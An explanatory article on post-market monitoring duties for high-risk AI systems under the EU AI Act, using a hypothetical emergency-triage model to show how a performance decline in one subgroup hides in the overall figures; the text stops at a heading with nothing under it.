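# Post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act and the detection of gradual decline across subgroups

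## High-risk AI systems and how their performance declines

Post-market monitoring means tracking a product after its sale to find faults that testing missed or that develop only in use. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long had to do it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, extends the practice to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications, scores borrowers or ranks emergency calls by urgency. The company behind such a system will have to keep reviewing experience from its use and check whether it needs correcting, a duty that applies from December 2027 for most high-risk uses. Staff usually notice when a system breaks down outright, but a decline that takes years and affects a single group of people is much easier to miss, even for a company that checks its figures every month.

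### A product-safety law for software

The Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates lifts or toys. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module within the New Legislative Framework, the common structure of EU product law. Under that framework, a manufacturer assesses its product against legal requirements before sale, in some cases with an outside body, and afterwards answers to national authorities that inspect products on the market. Article 74(1) of the Act extends the EU's general regulation on market surveillance to AI systems by including them in that regulation's references to a "product".

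Product law of this kind focuses on the moment of sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), non-binding guidance published for consultation in May 2026, a high-risk system must meet the requirements when it goes on the market or into service. Testing at that point makes sense for a toy, which will behave roughly the same way a year later. But an AI system's quality depends on the people and records it is later used on, and no test before sale can cover those.

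A system becomes high-risk by one of two routes. The first, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) labels the product safety route, covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. Software that helps to steer a surgical robot is a typical case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. A component now counts only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows that few of the Act's provisions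 apply directly for cars, aircraft, trains and machinery, and that the duty of post-market monitoring does not apply directly.

The second route to high-risk status is through Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, border control and the courts. A system that its maker intends for one of these uses is high-risk whether or not it is part of a product. The maker can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about people, such as their health. The European Commission takes the view that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so a system that only makes recommendations can be high-risk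 even if a person makes the final decision.

Three parties matter most for monitoring. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, uses the system in a professional capacity. The market surveillance authority is the national body that checks systems on the market and can order correction, withdrawal or recall. If one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system that runs on it, the Commission's AI Office generally replaces the national authority, except for Annex I products and a few other uses.

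These roles can overlap or change hands. A hospital that writes its own software and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. As the European Commission reminds deployers, a hospital that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it may take on the provider's obligations. Usually, though, the main duty to monitor falls on the company that built the model, which never meets the hospital's patients.

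### A triage system as a running example

A hypothetical system helps emergency departments decide whom to see first. It estimates a risk between 0 and 100% for each of 10,000 patients a month and flags those above a fixed threshold for quicker attention. Of the 10,000, 500 (5%) deteriorate within 30 days. One subgroup, such as speakers of a minority language or people with a particular chronic illness, makes up 5% of patients and deteriorates at the same rate as everyone else, so it contributes 500 patients a month, 25 of whom deteriorate.

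Emergency triage is an Annex III use, under point 5(d). The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments, but only if they do so without clinical assessment or diagnosis. This restriction affects which route makes a system high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a triage system that qualifies as a medical device is high-risk by the product route if it meets that route's conditions, and falls under Annex III if the product route does not apply. The example assumes that the system is not a medical device. A real product that predicts deterioration might well be a medical device, and it is hard to separate ranking patients from assessing them. The statistics that follow are the same in either case.

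### Why an unchanged model can get worse

A predictive model is a fixed rule that its developers fitted to past records. It captures how certain facts about patients (the inputs) were related to what later happened to them (the outcomes) when and where the training data were collected. The rule can stay the same while the hospital changes. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a paper on clinical prediction, calls the resulting decline in performance "aging."

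Such changes are generally called drift. Researchers describe its forms using X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes changes in P(X), the mix of inputs, P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, and P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome for a given set of inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. Suppose a large nursing home opens near the hospital and the share of patients over 80 rises. A patient of a given age with given readings has the same risk as before, but if the training data contained few patients over 80, the model may never have predicted well for them.

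Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, while patients who deteriorate look the same as such patients did before, as do those who recover. A bad influenza season might approximate label shift if it doubled the number of severe cases without changing how they present.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model treats a fast pulse as a warning sign, and over several years doctors prescribe more of a heart medicine that slows the pulse. Patients on the medicine may arrive with a normal pulse shortly before they deteriorate, so a normal pulse now indicates a higher risk than it did in the training data. If the medicine is common in one subgroup and rare elsewhere, the model will start to miss more cases, almost all of them in that subgroup.

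*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* notes that covariate and concept shift often occur together, because a new clinical practice or coding standard can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines the case in which the patients stay the same and only the recording changes, meaning which measurements staff take and when. If nurses stop measuring blood oxygen in everyone and measure it only in patients who look unwell, a missing value becomes a sign of health, which a model trained before the change cannot account for.

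The speed of a change matters as much as its kind. When hospitals switch diagnosis codes, as they did from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the inputs can look different from one day to the next. A plot of the data will show a step, and its cause can usually be identified, but a gradual change produces no step. The paper on the software library *dashi* (2026) contains a simulated example, a cohort of pregnant women in which the coding of gestational diabetes becomes so unreliable that women with and without the condition look much alike in the data. After audits and retraining, coding accuracy improves gradually through the third year, and the labels are consistent again by the fourth. The library compares each later batch of data with the performance measured at the start. It needs this fixed starting point because comparing each month with the previous one would show very little at any stage of a slow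 change.

### Four measures from one table

To say that a model has got worse, one needs a measure of how good it was. Suppose that in its first month the triage system produces these counts:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 425 | 950 | 1,375 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 8,550 | 8,625 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 425 of 500, or 85%. The other 75 patients deteriorated without a flag. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the system flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate, here 425 of 1,375, or 31%. Positive predictive value is the useful measure for a nurse looking at a flag, while sensitivity matters more to a patient who is about to deteriorate.

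Accuracy, the share of all patients the system classified correctly, is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is rare. Here it is just under 90%, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 95% while missing every case.

Calibration is how closely the risk scores match the frequencies that follow. As a rough check using the table, well-calibrated scores should average about 31% among flagged patients and about 0.9% among the rest, since 75 of those 8,625 deteriorated. Analysts normally check narrower bands of scores. For example, about one in five patients with a score near 20% should deteriorate. Calibration can fail even if sensitivity stays the same. If every score were half its proper value and the hospital halved its threshold to match, the system would flag the same patients, but the stated risks would all be too low.

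The forms of drift affect these measures differently, so monitoring only one of them is not enough. Suppose that the share of patients who deteriorate doubles to 10% during the influenza season. Under pure label shift, sensitivity stays at 85% and the false positive rate at 10%. Among 10,000 patients, the system now flags 850 true cases and 900 others. Positive predictive value rises from 31% to 49%, which looks like an improvement, but the model has not changed and its scores are now too low on average. Under covariate shift, scores that were right for every type of patient remain right, but sensitivity falls if more of the true cases now come from patients whose risk is just under the threshold. Concept shift can damage all four measures at once.

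### How a decline disappears in the average

Suppose more people in the subgroup start taking the heart medicine, until sensitivity there has fallen from 85% to 75%. Sensitivity stays at 85% for everyone else. The fractions in the table are monthly averages.

| | True cases a month | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 25 | 21.25 (85%) | 18.75 (75%) |
| All others | 475 | 403.75 (85%) | 403.75 (85%) |
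| Everyone | 500 | 425 (85%) | 422.5 (84.5%) |

A ten-point fall in the subgroup has become a half-point fall overall. The reason is that overall sensitivity is a weighted average, in which each group's weight is its share of the true cases:

overall sensitivity = 0.05 × (subgroup sensitivity) + 0.95 × (sensitivity for all others)

Any change in the subgroup's sensitivity therefore changes overall sensitivity by one-twentieth as much. Even if the system stopped flagging anyone in the subgroup, overall sensitivity would still be 80.75%. A subgroup's weight depends on its share of cases rather than its share of patients, so a group in which the outcome is rarer counts for even less. If its patients deteriorated at half the rate, the same subgroup would supply about 2.6% of the cases, and its ten-point decline would lower overall sensitivity by only about a quarter of a point.

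The system used to miss between three and four cases a month in the subgroup and now misses more than six. This is an increase of two-thirds, or 30 more people a year who deteriorate without a flag. Accuracy, the figure a vendor would probably advertise, drops by only 0.025 percentage points.

The decline could be even harder to see if it happened slowly or if performance improved for other patients. Over two years, it would lower overall sensitivity by only about 0.02 points a month. If sensitivity for all other patients rose from 85% to just over 85.5%, perhaps because the hospital recorded their data more carefully, overall sensitivity would not change. A provider that tracked only the overall figure would then have no reason to look further. Separate figures for the subgroup would show the ten-point drop, although with 25 cases a month, one more or one fewer detected case changes the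 monthly figure by four points.

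## What the AI Act requires of providers after a system is sold

The provider would detect the ten-point fall in the triage example only if it kept figures for the subgroup and compared them over time. Whether a provider has to do this depends mainly on Article 72 of the AI Act. The article requires every provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring, but it does not list measures, set an interval between checks or mention groups.

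### Article 72 paragraph by paragraph

Article 3(25) of the Act defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 72*). A provider that stores monthly figures but never reviews them is therefore not monitoring in the Act's sense.

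Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Software that sorts applications for a small employer can have lighter monitoring than software that ranks emergency patients. Proportionality is harder to apply to small subgroups. A decline in a group of 500 patients a month harms few people, which might justify spending little on detecting it, but some of those people may die, which would justify spending a lot. The article gives no rule for weighing the number of people harmed against the severity of the harm.

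Under paragraph 2 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime. The wording closely resembles that of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Because collection must be active, providers cannot simply wait for complaints. Complaints would be rare in the triage example anyway, since a patient whom the system failed to flag usually does not know that it should have flagged them. The Act does not define "systematically", but *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines "systematic" as pursuing set objectives in a planned, step-by-step way.

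The monitoring duty lasts for the system's lifetime, so it covers a decline that takes two years or ten. But the article does not require providers to compare performance against a fixed baseline, and a slow decline is easy to miss without one.

The data must also allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the main requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Because the test is legal compliance, a system can get somewhat worse and still pass. A provider that sees overall sensitivity fall from 85% to 84.5% could reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

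Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the hospital buys a speech-recognition tool to write up nurses' conversations with patients, and the tool makes more mistakes with accented speech. If the triage system uses those notes, its sensitivity for speakers of the minority language may fall, even though neither product has changed since it was tested.

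The duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers, meaning data on criminal matters that could jeopardise proceedings if disclosed. A company that sells face recognition to the police may therefore never see the cases in which its system identified the wrong person. It would need those cases to detect a rising error rate in one ethnic group.

Paragraph 3 requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. A provider must draw up that documentation before sale, so it has to plan its monitoring before seeing any results from use. This makes it harder to drop an embarrassing figure later, but it also means that a group nobody thought of at the start will be missing from the figures until someone revises the plan.

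Under paragraph 4, some providers do not need a separate monitoring system for the AI Act. If a product law listed in Section A of Annex I already requires a manufacturer to monitor its product, the manufacturer may add the elements the AI Act requires to its existing system and plan, provided that this gives equivalent protection. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have the same choice for systems under point 5 of Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring.

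The rules for medical devices are more specific than Article 72. OpenRegulatory's *Post-Market Surveillance Plan*, a template for device makers, lists what the Medical Device Regulation requires in such a plan, including "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefits and risks. If the triage system were a medical device, its maker would have to set these values in advance, which Article 72 does not require. Even a device maker might set a threshold only for overall sensitivity, not for each subgroup.

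The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own laws protect people at least as well. Article 72 does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect the article, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### How monitoring feeds into the provider's other duties

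Three other provisions connect Article 72 to the provider's other duties. One of them, Article 9(2)(c), requires the provider to use its monitoring data to evaluate risks it had not previously identified. Risk management under Article 9 is continuous and regularly reviewed, so in principle the provider can change its precautions as new data arrive. If hospitals reported several missed cases among patients on the heart medicine, the triage provider would have to assess the medicine as a source of risk and decide whether to change the model, the threshold or the instructions. It could do this only if the reports it received showed what the patients had in common.

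Article 17(1)(h) makes post-market monitoring part of the quality management system, the written policies and procedures a company uses to ensure that it follows the Act. Monitoring therefore becomes an ongoing task with staff, procedures and records. The Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies set up their quality management system in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest companies.

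Point 9 of Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the monitoring plan and a detailed description of how the provider evaluates performance after sale. A market surveillance authority can ask for this documentation, so it could see before any decline happened that a provider planned to track only overall accuracy. Whether the authority could object to this depends on what the Act requires for subgroups.

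### Whether providers must monitor subgroups

Article 72 does not mention groups, so a duty to monitor them would have to come from the phrase "continuous compliance". If the requirements in Section 2 concern groups, a provider needs data on groups to tell whether it still meets those requirements.

Several of those requirements concern groups. The instructions for use must describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used (Article 13(3)(b)(v)). The technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for these people or groups as well as its overall accuracy (Annex IV, point 3), and Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date. Article 15 requires the system to be designed to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require the provider to examine its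 data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

Suppose the triage system's instructions give a sensitivity of 85% for speakers of the minority language, but two years later the true figure is 75%. The instructions are now wrong, the documentation is out of date, and the system has not performed consistently for these patients. The provider could not learn any of this from an overall sensitivity of 84.5%. On this argument, Article 72 implicitly requires subgroup monitoring, because the provider could not evaluate compliance without it.

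The preamble to the Digital Omnibus partly supports the argument. In it, the European Parliament and Council describe bias detection and correction as a "substantial public interest" and list bias among the specific risks that the high-risk requirements address. They also extended the permission, now in Article 4a, to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. However, Article 4a does not require providers to process such data, so a provider that may lawfully collect data on ethnic origin could still decide that it has no need to.

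The case for leaving the choice to providers starts from the wording of Article 72. Monitoring must be proportionate and covers only "relevant data", which gives the provider room to decide what is relevant. Under the article, these data "may be provided by deployers" or collected by the provider from other sources. Deployers have their own monitoring duties, but this wording does not guarantee that a hospital will send outcomes broken down by language or illness, so the provider may not have the data to analyse those groups.

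The provisions on groups also have limits. The duty to describe group performance in the instructions applies only "when appropriate", and the contents listed in Annex IV are required only as applicable to the system. Article 10 covers the data sets for training, validation and testing, which are normally complete before the first sale. Its bias clause takes later use into account, with special attention to outputs that influence future inputs, but it still concerns how the provider prepares its data. Article 15 governs design, and a system whose overall accuracy holds steady arguably meets its requirement of consistent performance. The legislators also referred to groups in several other articles, so a provider could argue that they omitted groups from Article 72 on purpose.

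Courts have not yet decided whether providers must keep checking performance for each group, because the requirements of Section 2 do not yet apply. The case for such a duty is strongest where the provider has published a figure for a group or identified a risk to it. A provider that has stated that its system finds 85% of cases among minority-language speakers would struggle to explain how it could evaluate continuous compliance without checking that figure again. The case is much weaker for a group that the documentation does not mention. This gives providers a reason to publish figures for as few groups as they can justify, although an authority could object that a missing group should have been in the documentation from the start.

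Even a provider that accepts the duty can choose a measure that hides the decline. Annex IV refers to "accuracy", which reveals little when the outcome is rare. Of the 500 subgroup patients in the triage example, the system at first classifies about 449 correctly each month (89.75%). After sensitivity in the subgroup falls by ten points, it classifies about 446 correctly (89.25%), so a provider monitoring the subgroup's accuracy would see a drop of only half a percentage point.

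### A binding template becomes guidance

The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding set of detailed rules, by 2 February 2026. The act was to provide a template for the monitoring plan and list the elements every plan must include. If that list had included results by subgroup, every provider would have had to plan for them.

The Digital Omnibus removed this power in July 2026, five months after the deadline. The Commission must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call the template voluntary and say a reason for the change is to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

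This flexibility has some merit, because a single template would have had to suit exam-marking software, credit scores and emergency triage, which differ in how soon anyone learns whether an output was right. But it also lets a provider leave out the figures most likely to show a problem. Even after the amendment, Article 72(4) still refers to providers "using the template" when they fit the AI Act's elements into an existing system, and the word "voluntary" appears only in the preamble.

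The guidance could still recommend subgroup figures, and an authority might then ask a provider why it had ignored the recommendation. But the guidance is due only three months before the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems, so a provider that waits for it will have only that long to write its plan, agree on data with its customers and measure a starting level for each group.

### What the technical standards add

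Standards provide much of the practical detail in EU product law. Following them is voluntary, but a company that follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards under the AI Act, one of which is quality management, "including post-market monitoring processes".

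That standard, EN 18286, was the first to appear. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft had failed to win the required level of approval in a consultation that closed at the end of January. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July, and it has been in force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, especially with Article 17.

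The October 2025 draft of the standard, which may differ from the final text, requires the provider to monitor each system until it is no longer in use, to track whether its risk measures work, and to draw on feedback from outside the company, including from the people affected. If the provider cannot detect problems without the deployer's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk.

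The draft goes further than Article 72 on slow decline. It requires the provider to have a procedure that defines, as applicable, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The options include single events, tolerance ranges and "time-based performance deviations and shifts". A provider that followed this clause carefully would decide in advance how far performance may move, and over what period, before someone has to act.

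The draft contains much less on subgroups. It requires the provider to consider fundamental rights in its approach to monitoring. A note adds that this matters particularly for people at disproportionate risk of discrimination, but notes in European standards are explanatory and create no requirements. The draft does not call for separate performance figures for any group, and the provider sets its own quality objectives. If the triage provider chose an overall sensitivity of at least 80% as its objective, the system would still meet it, at 80.75%, even if it flagged nobody in the subgroup.

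The standards that might close this gap are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, so two providers could tolerate very different declines. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft on logging planned for publication on 30 May 2027, requires logs that help with post-market monitoring and gives changes in prediction accuracy as an example of what they can record. Where a possible harm is irreversible, providers must plan to keep logs until the harm can be identified and traced, which would help anyone reconstructing a decline years later.

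Group measures would naturally belong in a standard on bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, describes a draft with measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in AI systems and in the data used to build or assess them. The draft edition dates from November 2026. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, the Commission said it intends to issue guidelines to cover the interim if such standards are late. Until then, a provider that follows the one finished standard on quality management still has no agreed method for deciding whether a subgroup has fallen behind.

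### When the duty starts

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems but did not mention Article 72 when it set the new dates. This has left some doubt about whether providers already have to monitor their systems.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which on a literal reading includes Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan |
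| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most of the duties of providers. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* takes this view for products under Section A of Annex I. The original Act had delayed the classification rule "and the corresponding obligations" for those products until August 2027. Because the new delay is limited to Chapter III, the amendment would have brought their monitoring duty forward by a year, although it was intended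 to give companies more time.

That odd result is one reason to doubt the literal reading. Article 72 binds providers of high-risk systems, but a system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is in the part of Chapter III that does not yet apply. Monitoring is meant to evaluate compliance with Section 2, which does not yet apply either, and the plan is part of technical documentation that nobody yet has to produce. The legislators also gave the Commission until September 2027 to explain how to write a plan, which would be strange if providers had already needed one for 13 months.

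Article 111(2), the rule for older systems, supports the same reading. If a high-risk system goes on the market before Chapter III applies, the Act as a whole applies to its provider only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. A triage system launched today is therefore outside Article 72 for now, even if that article has applied since August. "The date of application of Chapter III" probably means the date the high-risk rules apply, because the preamble refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. The wording is arguably loose, since another part of the chapter, on the bodies that assess products, has applied since 2025, but the preamble's phrase fits the high-risk rules much better.

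The duty therefore probably starts when the classification rules apply, in December 2027 for the triage system and in August 2028 for Annex I products. A cautious provider would still begin monitoring earlier, because it will need figures from the first months of use to compare later results with.

### Older systems that decline without changing

The rule for older systems depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If one hospital starts using the triage system in November 2027, the provider could sell the identical software to another hospital in 2035 and owe neither of them post-market monitoring under the AI Act.

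Product law often treats existing products this way, but the approach does not cover one of the main ways a predictive model's performance declines. In the triage example, performance fell because prescribing changed while the software stayed the same. Such a decline can continue for years without the significant design change that would bring the system under the Act.

The rule may even discourage repairs. If the provider noticed the decline and retrained the model on data from recent patients, the new version might count as a significant change. The provider would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the assessment before sale. If it left the model alone, the AI Act would not impose these requirements. Other laws partly address this problem. For example, a medical device remains subject to the monitoring rules for devices, whatever its status under the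 AI Act.

Systems intended for use by public authorities are exempt only temporarily. Their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline would apply to triage software meant for state-run hospitals if such hospitals count as public authorities, but probably not to software sold only to private clinics. By 2030 an unchanged system could have been in use for several years. If its provider first measured sensitivity in the subgroup that summer and found 75%, it might well record 75% as normal and watch for declines from that level.

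## What deployers must monitor, record and pass on

Article 72 allows the provider to use data from deployers. In the triage example, the provider has little other data, because only the hospital knows who its patients were and what happened to them. Article 26, which takes effect with the other high-risk rules, requires hospitals to keep records and report dangers, but it does not require them to send the provider regular results.

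### The deployer's duties under Article 26

A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under paragraph 4, the deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Suppose the triage hospital has no interpreters at night, so nurses leave the symptoms field blank for many speakers of the minority language. The hospital controls that input and would probably have to address the missing data, but it does not control how many people take the heart medicine. It could therefore comply fully with paragraph 4 while sensitivity in the subgroup fell to 75%.

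Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, "where relevant", to inform the provider. It sets no interval and does not mention outcomes. Article 14 suggests that "operation" includes the quality of the results, because it requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to monitor its operation to detect "unexpected performance". A deployer could still argue that "operation" means less than "performance", the word in Article 72, and that a system that scores every patient within a second is operating normally even if the scores are wrong.

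A deployer has stricter duties if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The Act takes this notion of risk from EU product law, which limits it to dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Suspending the triage system would take it away from all 10,000 patients a month, although the problem affects only 500. A hospital that suspects a problem from a handful of cases therefore has a motive to wait for better evidence. A hospital that has never calculated a figure for the subgroup may not suspect a problem at all.

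A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer. A death after the triage system fails to flag a case could count as a serious incident. But the system misses 75 cases a month even when it performs as documented, so staff who review deaths one at a time cannot tell an expected miss from a sign of decline.

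### What the system logs and what the instructions explain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to post-market monitoring and to the deployer's own monitoring. For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to log. A triage log would normally contain the time, the inputs, the score and whether the system raised a flag. Nothing requires it to include the patient's later outcome, and the system usually could not record this by itself, because the patient deteriorates days later on a ward that uses a different database.

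The Act sets minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke lists the time of each use, the reference database, the input data for searches that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include input data for searches without a match, so if the system increasingly fails to recognise people from one ethnic group, the logs may not contain the images it failed to match.

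*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence for the oversight of AI agents, argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support oversight if it omits what the entries mean and how they relate to each other. For example, a triage entry with a score of 18% but no patient identifier cannot be matched to an outcome. Without the threshold, an analyst cannot tell whether the system should have flagged the patient, and without the model version, they cannot tell which software produced the score. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes version records among its proposed checks so that others can reproduce earlier states of a system.

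Under Article 13, the instructions must include the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may affect it, the oversight measures, and the maintenance the system needs and how often. Where relevant, they must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The list does not include which outcomes to collect, how to calculate sensitivity locally or what to send back. Providers may add these, and the draft quality management standard requires monitoring instructions in some cases. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation duties into questions for providers, including how they integrate feedback from deployers into their evaluation after sale. A provider would struggle to answer that question if it had not specified in the instructions what deployers should report.

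### One month of triage data on its way to the provider

In March the system scores 10,000 patients, writes 10,000 log entries and flags 1,375 people. By the end of April, at least 30 days have passed since each patient was scored, and the hospital's patient records show that 500 of the 10,000 deteriorated. Someone has to match those records to the log to find out that the system failed to flag 75 of the 500.

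Whether anyone does so depends first on the instructions. If these are only to "review performance periodically", the IT department may check that the software was available and fast, and report that it performed well that month. The hospital at least knows what to calculate if the instructions specify sensitivity at 30 days, both overall and for named groups.

The log may also never leave the hospital. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs that are under their control, but neither duty requires the hospital to send its copy to the provider. A provider that runs the software as an online service will already have the log, but it will still lack the outcomes, which stay in the patient records.

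A contract could settle this, but the Act does not require one on the subject. Article 25(4) obliges the provider to make a written agreement with the companies that supply components of its system, and there is no matching rule for its customers. The hospital also has to consider data protection law before it shares health data, and the AI Act's own permission to use sensitive data for bias checks comes with a ban on passing them on. What the provider can calculate depends on how much arrives:

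| What the provider receives | What it can calculate for March |
|---|---|
| Complaints and fault reports | None of the measures |
| The log | Share of patients flagged (13.75%) |
| The log and the outcomes of flagged patients | Also positive predictive value (31%) |
| The log and the outcomes of all patients | Also sensitivity (85%), the false positive rate (10%) and full calibration |
| All of the above and each patient's group | The same measures for the subgroup |

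Outcomes for flagged patients are the easiest to get, because staff follow these patients up anyway, but these outcomes are nearly useless for detecting this decline. The extra patients whom the system misses are not among those it flagged. When sensitivity in the subgroup falls by ten points, positive predictive value across all patients falls only from 30.9% to 30.8%.

Local thresholds can also distort the sensitivity figures. Suppose the instructions let each hospital choose its threshold, and a second hospital of the same size, short of beds, sets a higher one and catches only 75% of its cases. When its results are combined with the first hospital's, the provider sees overall sensitivity drop from 85% to 80%, although the model is no worse. A local threshold can also hide a real decline. Doctors who notice missed patients may lower the threshold until the subgroup's sensitivity is back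 at 85%, but the scores remain wrong and everyone gets more false alarms. The provider can apply one threshold to every hospital only if it receives the scores, not just the flags. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council recognise that bias can also result from what deployers do, and a badly chosen threshold could be an example.

Most hospitals are also too small to see the decline on their own. One with 1,000 patients a month would have about 30 true cases a year in the subgroup. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, its missed cases would rise from four or five a year to seven or eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 20 such hospitals, missed cases would rise from 90 a year to 150. Only the provider can add these up, but it needs data from hospitals that have noticed nothing wrong. A duty to inform "where relevant" is a poor way to get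 that data, because each hospital can reasonably conclude that it has nothing relevant to send.

### Logs that expire before the outcome is known

Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to match the triage log with outcomes at 30 days, but too short for many other uses, such as lending. EU banking rules generally treat a borrower as in default once a significant payment is more than 90 days late. A borrower who gets a loan in January, pays for a year and then stops would default around May of the following year, about ten months after the minimum period ended.

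The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" are a good argument for keeping credit-scoring logs for longer than six months. But under data protection law, an organisation may not keep personal data for longer than it needs them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* therefore calls for deletion policies that retain only necessary records. A lender that has written down in advance why it needs two or three years of logs is in a much better position than one that never deletes anything, but a cautious legal department may prefer to delete them after six months.

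Slow decline makes the problem worse, even where outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose that after two years the triage hospital's doctors begin to suspect that the system misses patients on the heart medicine. They would want to compare recent months with the first month. If the hospital has deleted the early logs, it has only the totals saved at the time, and those don't count these patients separately because nobody yet suspected a problem with them.

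The hospital might still rebuild the missing figures by running the original model on old patient records. However, *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation available for ten years, but not to keep the exact version of the model usable. After a few software updates, a provider could have a document that states a sensitivity of 85% but no way to check whether this was ever true of a particular group.

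### Banks and police forces

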